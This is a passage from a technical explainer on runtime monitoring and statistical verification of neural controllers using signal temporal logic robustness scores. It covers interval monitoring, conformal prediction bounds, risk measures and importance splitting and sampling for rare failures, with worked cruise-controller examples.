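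After 4 s, run A can score at most 0.5, because it cleared the 12 m mark by only half a metre after the alarm at 2 s. It can still score as low as −10 if the car hits the one in front at 5 s and stays there. Run B did not clear the mark, so it fails however it continues, with a final score between −10 and −0.5.

The interval can also be used to apply two of the conventions for truncated runs. A run fails under the weak convention when the interval's upper end is negative, and passes under the strong convention when the lower end is positive. If zero lies strictly between the two ends, the verdict is undecided.

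Deshmukh and colleagues state that their rules give exactly the interval of possible scores, but their proof shows only that the interval contains every possible score. The interval can be too wide, which can delay a verdict but cannot make it wrong. For example, the score of "d ≥ 5 or not d ≥ 5" at a future moment is the distance between the gap and 5 m, so it lies between 0 and 95. The rules treat the two halves as if they could vary independently, giving −5 to 95 for the first half, −95 to 5 for the second, and therefore −5 to 95 for the "or".

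To update the interval after each reading, the monitor stores a list of intervals at every node of the parse tree, covering only the times the formula can use. In the recovery rule, for instance, the list for the "if … then" covers 0 to 6 s, and the list for the predicate d ≥ 12 covers 0 to 8 s. The monitor runs the queue algorithm twice for each temporal operator, once for the lower ends and once for the upper ends. Deshmukh and colleagues tested it on large automotive models and on an automatic grading system for an online course. The simulations typically took several hours. In most experiments, stopping early saved 10–20% of that time, and the monitor added less than 1%.

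Without time limits in the formula, the interval is often uninformative. For "every request eventually gets a response", it covers the full range whatever has happened so far. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest a "nominal" score for such formulas, which uses only the readings so far. They prove that a monitor can compute it using memory that does not depend on the length of the run. This score can change sign later, so it does not settle the verdict.

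### Finding which readings caused a verdict

New readings can only narrow the interval, so once a run has violated the formula, the monitor can miss what happens next. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle whose speed must stay below 10 for 100 time units. The speed passes 10 at time 20, peaks at 15 at time 30, falls back below 10 at time 35, and goes over the limit again from 40 to 45. The upper end of the interval drops to −5 at time 30 and stays there, so it doesn't show that the first violation ended or that a second one began. Earlier monitors that restart after a violation can find the second violation, but they do not show the speed coming back down.

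Zhang and colleagues track the causes of a verdict instead. The violation epoch is the set of pairs of a predicate and a moment that make the formula false. For a violated "and" or "always", it includes the causes of whichever parts are violated. An "or" or "eventually" is false only when all its parts are, so the epoch includes the causes of every part.

In run B, the epoch at 4 s contains four pairs: d ≥ 10 at 2 s, and d ≥ 12 at 2, 3 and 4 s. The alarm at 3 s is not a cause because the car has until 5 s to recover.

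After each reading, their first monitor reports whether that reading has just become a cause of violation, a cause of satisfaction, or neither. On run B, it reports a cause of violation only at 4 s. The readings at 2 and 3 s also became causes at 4 s, but the monitor reports only on the latest reading, so an engineer needs the epoch for the full explanation.

The second monitor measures how far the latest reading is from being a cause of a violation. For the nine readings in run B, it gives 9, 7, 4, 2, −0.5, 1, 1.5, 3 and 1. The value is negative only at 4 s, and the later values show that the car got back within the rules. No information is lost, because the upper end of the ordinary interval can always be recovered as the smallest of these values so far. Zhang and colleagues report that neither monitor takes much longer to run than the ordinary one.

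"Cause" has a narrow meaning here. For a neural controller, an engineer can use the epoch to find which readings broke the rule, and therefore which part of the run to examine, but not why the network braked too late.

### Waiting for the score or predicting it

*RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a library for monitoring robots and other machines, waits until it has enough readings to give an exact score. It rewrites a formula about the future as one about the past and evaluates it once the horizon has passed. For example, "if there is a request now, there is a grant within 5 time units" becomes "if there was a request 5 time units ago, there has been a grant since". The score is the same but arrives 5 time units later.

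For the full cruise-controller property, this means waiting until 8 s, even on run B, where the violation is certain at 4 s. An engineer who needs earlier warnings could monitor only the "if … then" part, which has a horizon of 2 s, so the score for the alarm at 2 s would arrive at 4 s. RTAMT can also score completed runs. It accepts readings at regular or irregular intervals and connects to Simulink and the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for robot software. Its core is available in Python and in C++, which is faster.

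A third option is to predict the verdict. The interval allows any continuation within the signal's range, however unlikely, so when run A's gap is 10.5 m at 7 s, it still allows a crash one second later. If the gap can change by at most 6 m/s, it cannot fall below 4.5 m by then, and the interval's lower end rises from −5 to −0.5. A neural network can learn patterns of this kind from past runs, but it may predict the wrong verdict with high confidence when a sensor fails.

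*On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) presents a network meant to prevent such errors. After training, the network becomes a circuit of logic gates in which each signal is true, false or unknown. The gates can combine signals cautiously, so that "false and unknown" is false but "true and unknown" is unknown. The circuit stores earlier readings in a memory whose values all start as unknown. Damera and colleagues use the formula's temporal operators to calculate how large this memory must be.

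Circuits made entirely of gates that respect missing information have two proven guarantees. If every input is unknown, the output at that step is unknown. If a known input becomes unknown, the output may become unknown too, but it cannot flip between true and false. Training does not always produce such a circuit. The last step replaces other gates with suitable ones only if this lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so some unsuitable gates may remain. The guarantees also cover only missing inputs, so a prediction made from complete inputs can still be wrong. A statistical check that counted predictions as verdicts would include the network's errors in its estimate of p.

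### What happens between the readings

Run A satisfies the cruise-controller property at its nine readings, but the car may still have violated it. The verdict depends on how a tool fills in the values between readings. If the gap changed at a steady rate from one reading to the next, it fell below 10 m at about 1.67 s and had reached only 10.7 m two seconds later, so the car did not recover in time. Under this assumption, run A scores about −0.47 instead of 0.5. RTAMT's monitors for irregular readings hold each value constant until the next one arrives, which keeps the score at 0.5.

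If the requirement is about the logged readings, 0.5 is the right answer. If it is about the car's behaviour between readings as well, the engineer needs a limit on how much the gap can change in that time. Fainekos and Pappas express this limit as a function E, where E(Δ) is the most the signal can change in a time Δ. If the gap changes by at most 6 m/s, E(Δ) = 6Δ.

A limit on the signal's movement is not enough if a time window contains no readings. In one of the paper's examples, the formula is $G_{[2.2,4.2]}\,p$, the signal lasts 2.4 s and readings come every half second. The last reading is at 2 s, so none falls between 2.2 and 4.2 s, and the "always" comes out true because there is nothing to check. But the signal continues until 2.4 s, and p could be false for the last 0.2 s.

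Their method therefore makes the formula harder to satisfy by adjusting its time intervals before computing the score. If Δ is the longest step between readings, each "eventually" and "until" interval shrinks by Δ at both ends, while each "always" interval grows by the same amount at both ends. An "eventually" window that starts between two readings covers slightly different times from one that starts at a reading, so the required event must happen far enough inside the window to fall within both. An "always" interval must include the readings just outside its window because the signal near the edge could resemble them.

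Write φ′ for the tightened formula and ρ(φ′) for its score on the readings. The result is

$$\rho(\varphi') > E(\Delta) \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \text{the continuous signal satisfies } \varphi .$$

Between readings, the signal can move by at most E(Δ), which is less than the margin, so it cannot cross the threshold of any predicate that the verdict depends on. Every window also contains a reading if Δ is less than a third of the formula's shortest time interval and the run continues past the horizon of the tightened formula. The run in the empty "always" example is too short to meet the second condition. If the score is not above E(Δ), the test is inconclusive, and the engineer can try a smaller step.

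Fainekos and Pappas apply the test to the signal sin t + sin 2t, which changes by at most 3 per unit of time. With a reading every 0.2 time units, the signal can change by at most 0.6 between readings. The score for the tightened formula is about 0.74, which is positive, so the continuous signal satisfies the original formula.

One-second readings are far too sparse for the cruise controller. The gap can move by 6 m between readings, so a score of 0.5 m can't rule out a violation between them. The step is also too long for the 2-second recovery window, which would shrink to a single instant. If the score stayed at 0.5 m, the step would have to be under 1/12 of a second to keep the gap from moving by 0.5 m between readings. But more frequent readings could also lower the score, and they would reveal the violation if the gap followed straight lines between the current readings.

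A second theorem, which also covers violations, applies when the readings are evenly spaced and every time limit in the formula is a whole number of steps. The continuous score then differs from the sampled one by at most E(Δ), provided that the run is long enough or that every interval starts at zero. If the formula contains "until", the sampled score must use the version in which p still holds when q becomes true. The cruise-controller property meets these conditions with one-second readings, so run A's continuous score lies between −5.5 and 6.5. Showing that a run violates the formula in continuous time requires a sampled score below −E(Δ).

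### A bound on movement for a neural controller

Finding E is the hard part with a neural controller, because nobody has a simple formula for its behaviour. Fainekos and Pappas show a way round this in an example with a conventional controller. The state x of their system changes according to

$$\dot{x} = Ax - b\,\mathrm{sat}(cx),$$

where A is a matrix, b and c are vectors, and the function sat clips the feedback to between −1 and 1. The system starts in a region that it cannot leave, and every state in that region is within a distance r of the origin. Since the clipped feedback is never larger than 1, the speed of the state is at most ‖A‖r + ‖b‖, where the double bars denote size. Fainekos and Pappas simulated the system in steps of at most 0.001 s but tested only samples up to 0.045 s apart, between which the output could move by about 0.218. The tightened formula scored about 0.237, just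 enough to settle the property.

This bound depends on the limit on the feedback but not on how the controller computes the feedback, so the same calculation works for a neural network whose commands the simulator clips. The region in the example, however, comes from a stability analysis of that particular feedback, and such an analysis rarely exists for a network. The simulator's own limits can replace the region. If both cars always travel forwards at no more than 40 m/s, the gap changes at 40 m/s at most, whatever the network does. With this bound, a score of 0.5 m requires steps shorter than 1/80 of a second.

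A bound for each step would usually be much smaller than a single bound for the whole run. Suppose the log also records how fast the gap is changing, and the limits on braking and acceleration keep that rate from changing faster than 12 m/s². If the gap is closing at 3 m/s, it can move by at most 3 × 0.1 + ½ × 12 × 0.1² = 0.36 m in the next tenth of a second. Fainekos and Pappas propose such local bounds as future work, but their published theorems use a single bound. They also mention estimating the bound from the readings, but a run can move faster than anything in the sample, so the result would depend on the quality of the estimate.

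Some changes in a simulation are sudden. If another car cuts in, the distance to the car ahead can drop from 30 m to 12 m in an instant, and a bound based on maximum speed doesn't cover that. The engineer could have the simulator log a reading just before and just after each such event and apply the bound to the stretches in between. Noise causes a similar problem when the formula refers to a measured gap. An error of up to 0.1 m can change the difference between two measurements by 0.2 m, however close together they are, so a score below 0.2 is inconclusive at any sampling rate. Using the simulator's true gap in the formula avoids this. All of these bounds apply to the exact solution of the simulator's equations, and Fainekos and Pappas ignore the numerical error in solving them. If that error could be as large as the remaining margin, the engineer has to add it to E.

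## What do scores add when estimating how often a system fails?

A run fails when its robustness score is negative, so the failure probability is the probability of a negative score. (Runs that score exactly zero still need a yes-or-no verdict.) Counting failures estimates only this probability. Keeping every run's score lets an engineer estimate the whole score distribution, which is the probability F(r) that a random run scores r or less, for every margin r.

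By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the number of runs that Okamoto's bound requires to estimate one probability is enough to estimate the whole distribution of scores, F(r) for every r at once, with the same precision and confidence. With 18,445 runs of the cruise controller, an engineer could estimate how often the car fails, how often it scores below 0.4 m and how often it scores below 2 m, all to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The share of negative scores is the share of failed runs, so the estimate of the failure probability is no better than before, and any gain has to come from the rest of the distribution.

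### The mean score

The simplest summary of the scores is their average. *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2013) applies it to the Schlögl system, a network of four chemical reactions in which the number of molecules, X, settles at either a low or a high level. The paper's formula, $F_{[0,10]}\,G_{[0,15]}\,(X \ge 300)$, requires X to stay at or above 300 for 15 time units, starting at some time within the first 10.

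About 46% of 10,000 runs satisfied the formula. A system that hovers around 300 and keeps crossing it could produce the same figure. The scores rule that out, because they form two separate peaks. The successful runs scored 170 on average and the failed ones −240. The overall mean was −53, which is typical of neither group. If p is the satisfaction probability, the three averages are related by

$$E[\rho] = p\,E[\rho \mid \rho > 0] + (1-p)\,E[\rho \mid \rho < 0],$$

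so a mean score can hide both how often runs fail and how badly. Suppose 99 runs score 1 and one scores −5. The mean is 0.94, although 1% of the runs failed. A second controller that scores 0.5 on every run has a lower mean and no failures. In a more extreme case, ten runs at 20 and ninety at −1 have a mean of 1.1 with a failure rate of 90%.

For similar systems, the mean score is often a fair guide to the satisfaction probability. The correlation between the two was 0.97 when Bartocci and colleagues varied one reaction rate, and 0.84 when they varied the threshold of 300 instead. They also used the mean score to choose a reaction rate, penalizing rates whose satisfaction probability fell below 0.75. After about 3,440 runs, the search settled near the top of the permitted range, where every run succeeded and the mean score was 349. Counting successes alone could not have distinguished between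 settings at which every run succeeded.

### Value at risk

Two measures from finance describe the bad end of the distribution. Both treat the negative of the score as a cost, so a lower value is better. The value at risk at level β is the smallest cost that at least a share β of runs do not exceed:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\beta = \inf\{z : P(-\rho \le z) \ge \beta\}.$$

If the value at risk at the 90% level is −0.38, then 90% of runs score at least 0.38. The conditional value at risk is the average cost of the runs beyond that point, which for a continuous distribution is

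$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = E\big[-\rho \mid -\rho \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\beta\big].$$

In the example with 99 scores of 1 and one of −5, the value at risk at the 95% level is −1, which looks safe. The worst five runs average −0.2, so the conditional value at risk is 0.2, which is positive because it includes the size of the one failure.

Value at risk at the 95% level is −0.5 or lower exactly when at least 95% of runs score 0.5 or more, so an engineer could get the same answer by raising the pass mark to 0.5 and counting the runs that meet it. Conditional value at risk depends on how bad the worst runs are, so a few extreme runs missing from the sample could change it greatly. A guaranteed bound on it, or on the mean, therefore requires a further assumption, usually that all scores lie in a known range.

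*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses these measures to compare neural controllers that steer a car through a double left turn in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each controller ran 1,000 times with random starting positions and steering noise. The two best controllers both received the car's full state. One learned to imitate a controller built into CARLA, and the other used a learned control barrier function, which marks the boundary of a safe region the car should not leave. Each cell in the table gives the imitation controller first and the barrier controller second. The score bounds hold with 99% confidence.

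| Requirement | Runs that satisfied it | Mean score is at least | 85% of runs score at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within 2.25 m of the path | 97.5% / 86.3% | 0.25 / 0.38 | 0.17 / −0.14 |
| The same, but only after 10 s | 97.5% / 100% | 0.25 / 0.81 | 0.17 / 0.94 |
| Within 5 s, come within 1.25 m of the path and stay there for 5 s | 100% / 99.8% | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.16 |
| After 10 s, correct any error of 1.25 m within 5 s, for at least 5 s | 70.3% / 97.4% | −0.13 / −0.13 | −0.09 / 0.02 |
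| Turn back towards the path within 2 s of any such error | 100% / 100% | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.47 |

The barrier controller has the better mean on the first requirement, although it failed more than five times as often as the other controller. On the fourth, the bounds on the two means are almost identical, although one controller failed in 30% of runs and the other in 3%. The last column ranks the controllers correctly in both cases, but so does simply counting failures.

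Scores can reveal differences between controllers that success rates barely show. For the third requirement, the success rates differ by only two runs in 1,000, but 85% of the imitation controller's runs have a margin of at least 0.58 m, compared with 0.16 m for the barrier controller. Together with the second row, this shows that the barrier controller is weak in the first few seconds and strong afterwards. The margins in the fifth row are harder to interpret because that requirement combines a distance in metres with an angle in radians.

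The guarantees weaken further into the tail. To allow for sampling error, Lindemann and colleagues raise the level β by $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$, which is 0.051 for 1,000 runs and 99% confidence. This pushes the 95% level past 100%, where their formula gives no finite bound, so the figures they report for that level do not follow from it. Their bounds on the conditional value at risk were even looser. For the imitation controller on the first requirement, the bounds at the 85% level were −2.35 and 1.44. They had cut off all scores below −1.25, so the negated score could never exceed 1.25 and the upper bound ruled nothing out. They dropped the measure for the other four requirements.

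### Risk under a different sensor

Cleaveland and colleagues had far more data for their small racing car. They trained six neural controllers and ran each 50,000 times under each of three models of the car's laser scanner. The controllers had trained on the first model, which gives true distances with a little noise. The second drops 5 of the 21 beams in each run, because reflective surfaces can disrupt a real scanner. The third generates readings with a neural network trained on real scanner data.

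At the 90% level, the value at risk was negative for all six controllers on the model they were trained on and positive for all six on the other two. The ranking also changed. The controller with the lowest risk on the first model had the highest on the third, and the one with the lowest risk on the third had ranked fifth on the first.

The conditional measure was a useful warning about another controller. With dropped beams, this controller had the lowest value at risk of the six, but two others had a lower conditional value at risk because their worst runs were less severe. On the third model, the controller ranked fourth by both measures.

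Cleaveland and colleagues also tested their theorem on how far the risk in a second system can exceed the risk in the first. For the controller that did best on the third model, the conditional value at risk was 0.08 with dropped beams. Adding 1.55 for the difference in trajectories gave a bound of 1.63 for the third model, where the measured value was 0.10. They used the same sum for the ordinary value at risk, but this is not valid in general, because the value at risk of a sum can exceed the sum of the values at risk. The method also needs paired runs of both systems, and an engineer with runs of the second system can measure its risk directly.

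Results for the underwater vehicle were more encouraging. Each of four controllers ran 5,000 times in a simplified model and 300 times in a detailed physics simulator, and the same two had the lowest risk in both. But a third controller's conditional value at risk rose from −5.3 in the simplified model to 8.8 in the detailed one, while its ordinary value at risk stayed negative.

### A bound on the next run's score

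Conformal prediction uses past scores to bound the next one. It assumes only that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, which is always true of independent runs of the same system.

Suppose an engineer has 99 scores and is about to make one more run. Among all 100 scores, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. It falls below the fifth-lowest of the 99 only if at most four of the old scores are below it, which means that it ranks among the lowest five of the 100. The probability of that is 5%, so the new run scores at least as much as the fifth-lowest old score with probability at least 95%. (Ties can only raise this probability.) In general, a new run scores at least the k-th lowest of n old scores with probability at least

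$$1 - \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

The 95% is an average over both the 99 runs and the new one. If a set of 99 happens to contain few bad runs, its fifth-lowest score can be so high that fewer than 95% of future runs reach it. If scores vary continuously, the binomial distribution implies that this happens for about 44% of sets, and that for 2.5% of sets, fewer than 90% of future runs reach that score.

An engineer who will rely on one set of runs for years may want a confidence statement about that set. The second-lowest of the 99 scores provides one. More than 5% of future runs would score below it only if at most one of the 99 runs came from the worst 5% of the distribution, and the chance of that is under 4%. So with 96% confidence, at least 95% of future runs will score at least that high.

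If the second-lowest of the 99 scores is positive, the engineer can conclude that at most 5% of runs fail. Counting failures leads to the same conclusion, because a positive second-lowest score just means that no more than one of the 99 runs failed. The score adds a margin. If it is 0.3 m, the engineer can conclude with the same confidence that at least 95% of future runs will have at least 0.3 m to spare.

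### Forecasting the rest of a run

The same calculation works for a run still in progress. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to forecast the rest of a run from its first part, then use other runs to measure how wrong the forecasts tend to be.

Suppose the cruise controller's first four readings are 14, 12, 9 and 7 m, and the network's forecast for the rest gives a score of 1.2 for the whole run. The engineer has made such forecasts at 3 s on 99 earlier runs and recorded the forecast score minus the actual score each time. If the 95th-smallest of these errors is 0.8, the error on the new run is at most 0.8 with probability at least 95%. The final score is then at least 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. At the same moment, the interval of all possible scores runs from −10 to 2, so the forecast gives a much more useful answer,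 though it is sometimes wrong.

Runs A and B start with these four readings, so both get the bound of 0.4. Run A ends with a score of 0.5, but run B ends with −0.5 and is one of the misses. The 95% applies across all runs, and Lindemann and colleagues point out that their probabilities are not conditional on what the monitor has observed. If sharp drops in the gap are rare, the bound could be wrong half the time after such a drop and still hold on 95% of runs overall.

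This is the direct method. The indirect method puts an error bound on the forecast state at each future step and takes the worst score that any trajectory within these bounds could have. This shows the engineer which predicate might be violated and when. For all the bounds to hold at once, the method divides the permitted error rate by the number of steps. With 200 steps and a 5% error rate, each step gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs (the runs used to measure the forecast errors), compared with 19 for the direct method.

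Lindemann and colleagues tested the direct and indirect methods on a simulated F-16 fighter that has to stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration runs and a 5% error rate. The direct bound held in 96 of 100 test runs. The indirect method was more cautious. No run that either method classified as safe violated the requirement.

The direct method was also tested in CARLA on an imitation controller and a barrier controller, with two requirements and only 200 calibration runs. The bound held on between 92 and 98 of 100 test runs, within the variation expected from samples of this size. At most two runs per test were declared safe and then failed. That figure alone does not show that a monitor is useful, since one that never declares a run safe would make no such mistakes.

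The network forecasts the car's state, not its score, so the engineer can change the formula without retraining the network. The direct method then only requires measuring the errors again on the same calibration runs.

The guarantee also covers only one moment chosen in advance, such as 3 s. A monitor that issues a new bound at every reading has many chances to be wrong during a run. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) reports separate results for calibration at a random time and calibration over whole episodes, both at a 10% error rate. A bound that holds with 90% probability at a random moment may still fail at least once in most runs. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) deals with futures that can branch, such as when the car ahead may brake or turn off. A single forecast between the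 two branches would need a wide error bound to cover both.

### When deployment differs from calibration

All these bounds assume that the new run comes from the same distribution as the old ones. That assumption breaks when a controller is calibrated in a simulator and then deployed on a real road, so the stated 95% may no longer hold.

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, correct for this if the engineer knows a limit on how far the deployment distribution is from the calibration distribution. One distance they allow is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If it is at most ε, a bound that holds with probability 95% in calibration holds with probability at least 95% − ε in deployment. The engineer can offset this loss by calibrating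 for a higher probability.

With 99 runs and a shift of at most 0.03, the calibration bound has to hold with probability 98%, so the second-lowest score replaces the fifth-lowest as the bound. With a shift of 0.04, the bound must be the lowest score. If the shift could be 0.05 or more, it uses up the whole permitted error rate, and adding calibration runs doesn't help.

Small changes at each step can add up to a large shift over a run. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, an aircraft has to stay above 60 feet for 105 time steps, with a permitted error rate of 20%. Independent noise in its altitude at each step has a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 in deployment. The total variation distance between calibration and deployment is about 0.07 for a single reading but more than 0.4 for the whole run, which is over twice the permitted error rate. It is better to bound the shift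 in the forecast errors, which cannot exceed the shift in the runs and may be much smaller. Calibration runs alone are not enough to determine the size of either shift.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, face the same problem when learning STL formulas from recorded behaviour. They estimate the shift from a small set of deployment runs and weight each calibration score by how many times as likely such a run is in deployment as in calibration. For example, if it rains in 10% of calibration runs and 20% of deployment runs, each rainy run counts double and each dry run counts slightly less than once. The result depends on the accuracy of the estimated weights, and no weighting can make up for conditions that never occurred in calibration.

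A monitor can also cause a shift by acting on its own forecasts. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a safety override takes control whenever the worst score within the forecast region is negative. Calibration runs without overrides do not cover the situations that follow one, so the engineer has to calibrate with the override switched on.

### Choosing between counting and scoring

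If the engineer wants only the failure probability, scores help only if the engineer assumes something about their distribution. Suppose 1,000 runs produce no failures, and the scores look normally distributed with a mean of 2 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A run fails when its score is below zero, which is four standard deviations below the mean, so the failure probability would be about 1 in 30,000. From the failure count alone, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability is below 0.3%.

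The more cautious figure may well be right. If a lorry cuts in on one run in 500 and always causes a crash, the true failure probability is at least 0.2%, but there is a 13.5% chance that none of the 1,000 runs includes a lorry. Runs without a lorry give no information about what happens when one cuts in, so fitting the curve more carefully would not help.

Scores are more useful for detecting a change. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 1 m, and a software update lowers the average by 0.5 m while raising the failure probability from 0.1% to 0.5%. With 100 runs before the update and 100 after, the drop in the average is about 3.5 times its standard error, so the engineer would almost certainly notice it. More than half the time, neither batch would contain a failure. However, the drop does not show how much more often the system now fails, so the engineer still has to count failures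 to estimate that.

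## How do scores help estimate very rare failures?

Suppose a cruise controller fails on one run in a million. A million plain runs then contain one failure on average, and there is a 37% chance that they contain none. If $p_f$ is the failure probability, the standard error of the estimate from $N$ plain runs, as a fraction of $p_f$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p_f}{N\,p_f}}.$$

Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100 million runs if one run in a million fails. At 2.5 seconds per run, the speed of the fuel-controller model, this would take one computer almost eight years. Okamoto's bound does not help, because an estimate within 0.01 of the true probability cannot distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a million.

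Robustness scores show which successful runs came closest to failing. Importance splitting uses them to select which runs to copy and continue, and importance sampling uses them to identify which random events to make more common.

### Importance splitting

Kahn and Harris used importance splitting in 1951 to calculate how often a neutron gets through a thick shield. Very few do, but any that does must first reach the middle, so the calculation can proceed in stages. Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards (2013), in *Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking Rare Properties*, extended the method to temporal-logic formulas.

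Take the requirement that the gap to the car in front always stays at 5 m or more. A run's score is its smallest gap minus 5, and the run fails if the score drops below zero. The procedure is:

1. Choose falling score levels that end at zero, such as 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0.
2. Start 1,000 runs. Stop each one when its score drops below 10, and save its state. Drop the runs that reach the horizon first.
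3. Replace each dropped run with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. Continue all 1,000 from their saved states, with fresh random numbers, until they drop below 8 or reach the horizon.
4. Do the same for the remaining levels.
5. Multiply the shares of runs that crossed each level.

If the levels are $\ell_1 > \ell_2 > \dots > \ell_m = 0$ and S is the score, the product estimates

$$p_f = P(S<\ell_1)\,\prod_{k=2}^{m} P(S<\ell_k \mid S<\ell_{k-1}).$$

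Suppose one run in ten crosses each of the six levels. The estimate is then $0.1^6$, or one in a million, and each factor rests on about 100 crossings. By the formula that Jegourel and colleagues use, the squared relative error is at least

$$\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{1-0.1}{0.1} = 0.054,$$

which gives a relative standard error of at least 23% and a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.8 in a million. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision, compared with 6,000 here, many of them only partial. The formula gives a minimum because copies of one run share a history and are not independent.

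The saved state must include everything that affects the rest of the run, such as positions, speeds, any internal memory of the neural controller and the deadlines the monitor is tracking. Nested operators can make the monitor's part of this state large. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (Jegourel, Legay and colleagues, 2015) gives the example $F_{[0,k_1]}(\psi \lor G_{[0,k_2]}\,\varphi)$, for which a monitor may have to remember the value of ψ at about $k_2$ steps. The paper's logic excludes such formulas because splitting constantly copies these states, sometimes between computers.

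Splitting also requires randomness after a run is copied. If only the starting position is random, every copy repeats the same run.

### Scores that can serve as levels

A program must be able to compute the score on an unfinished run, and every failing run must pass every level. Jegourel and colleagues also require that a run never moves back across a level. Ideally, one unfinished run would have a worse score than another exactly when it is more likely to fail, but knowing which run is more likely to fail would already solve the problem.

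For an "always" requirement, the lowest score so far meets these conditions. It never rises, and once it is negative, the run has permanently failed. In run A from the first section, the lowest score so far for the gap requirement is 9, then 7, 4 and 2, and it stays at 2 until the end.

Jegourel and colleagues derive levels by writing the failure as a formula and finding a chain of easier formulas, each implied by the next harder one. For example, a gap that falls below 5 m must first have fallen below 7 m, assuming it started above that, and before that must have been below 9 m. Levels can also be based on time. In the 2015 paper, the rare event was that 20 computers failed to elect a leader for 420 steps, and the levels were 70, 140, 210 steps and so on without a leader. The probability of the rare event was close to one in a million. A version with 20 levels took 7.3 seconds, compared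 with an estimated 30 hours for plain sampling at the same precision.

This use of time doesn't work when the failure is an "eventually", such as a collision within 10 seconds. Suppose the first level is "a collision within 20 seconds", which is easier to reach. A run that first collides at 17 seconds reaches that level, but it has already passed the 10-second limit, so no continuation can take it to the next level.

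An "eventually" inside an "always" causes a different problem. In the cruise controller's recovery rule, a gap below 10 m must grow to at least 12 m within 2 seconds. Scored only on the readings so far, run A gets −1 at 2 s and −3 at 3 s, then rises to 0.5 at 4 s when the car recovers. A program that stopped the run at the first negative score would count a success as a failure. Deshmukh and colleagues compute the interval of possible scores, and its upper end avoids this problem because it never rises. But for the alarm at 2 s in run B, the upper end stays at 88 until the deadline and then drops to −0.5. It takes no values in between that could be used as levels, and by the time it drops the run has already failed.

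An engineer can fill such gaps with a heuristic, for example one that combines the current gap with the time left. *An Effective Heuristic for Adaptive Importance Splitting in Statistical Model Checking* reports that levels taken from the logic alone can be too coarse and that heuristic scores improve performance. For formal models, a program can derive a score by counting the transitions from each state to the failure. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) points out that this is ineffective when the failure is rare because of its timing, and adds the model's timers to the score.

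### Choosing the levels

Evenly spaced levels can differ greatly in how hard they are to reach. In a chemical network, Jegourel and colleagues estimated how often the number of molecules of one type exceeds 460, with levels every 10 molecules from 390. Of the runs that passed 390, 30% also passed 400, but only 2% of those that passed 450 also passed 460. Each estimate took 8,000 runs, whereas plain sampling would need about 15,000 times as many to see the event once on average. The estimates averaged 8.1 in a billion, but their standard deviation was larger, at 12.9 in a billion.

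An adaptive version chooses the levels as it goes. It completes all the runs, sorts them by score, and sets the next level so that a fixed share of them reaches it. It then restarts the others from the points where those runs reached that level. With a share of 10%, it chose levels for the chemical network that were 18 molecules apart at first and about 5 apart at the end.

Because the same runs determine both the level and the share that passes it, the estimate is slightly too high on average. This bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With 1,000 runs and factors of 0.1, it is about 5% for a probability of one in a million, well below the random error of 23%. Overestimating the probability of failure is also less dangerous than underestimating it. Memory use is a bigger drawback, since the adaptive version has to store whole runs. The 2015 paper therefore suggests using the adaptive version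 to find good levels, then running the simpler version with those levels on many computers.

### Importance sampling

Suppose another car cuts in on one run in 1,000, the controller crashes on 10% of those runs, and it never crashes otherwise. The failure probability is then one in 10,000. If the engineer changes the simulation so that a car cuts in on half of all runs, 1,000 runs contain about 50 crashes. Cut-ins are now 500 times too common, so each crash counts as 1/500 of a crash, and the estimate is (50/500)/1,000, or one in 10,000. Plain sampling would take about 500,000 runs to produce 50 crashes.

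In general, let $x_i$ be all the random choices in run i, $f_0$ their original probability density and $f_\theta$ the new one. The estimate is

$$\hat p_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{f_0(x_i)}{f_\theta(x_i)}\;\mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}],$$

where the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. In a long run it is a product over many random choices, so it can become extreme. If a run uses 200 noise values and each is only 10% more likely under the new distribution, its weight is about 5 in a billion.

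The best possible $f_\theta$ would be the original distribution restricted to failing runs. Every weight would then equal $p_f$, so a single run would give $p_f$ exactly, but constructing this distribution requires knowing $p_f$. The cross-entropy method approximates it using a family of distributions with adjustable parameters. In each round, the program draws runs from the current distribution and keeps the lowest-scoring ones, typically between 1% and 20%. It then adjusts the parameters to make those runs as likely as possible, weighting each by its likelihood ratio. The cut-off score falls each round until it reaches the failure threshold. With only pass/fail verdicts, the program would have no basis for adjusting the parameters until a run failed.

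A distribution that produces many failures can still give a bad estimate. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2016) warn in *Rare Events for Statistical Model Checking* that if its failures are not distributed like those of the original distribution, the result can be an "underestimated probability with overestimated confidence".

### Tests on learned driving systems

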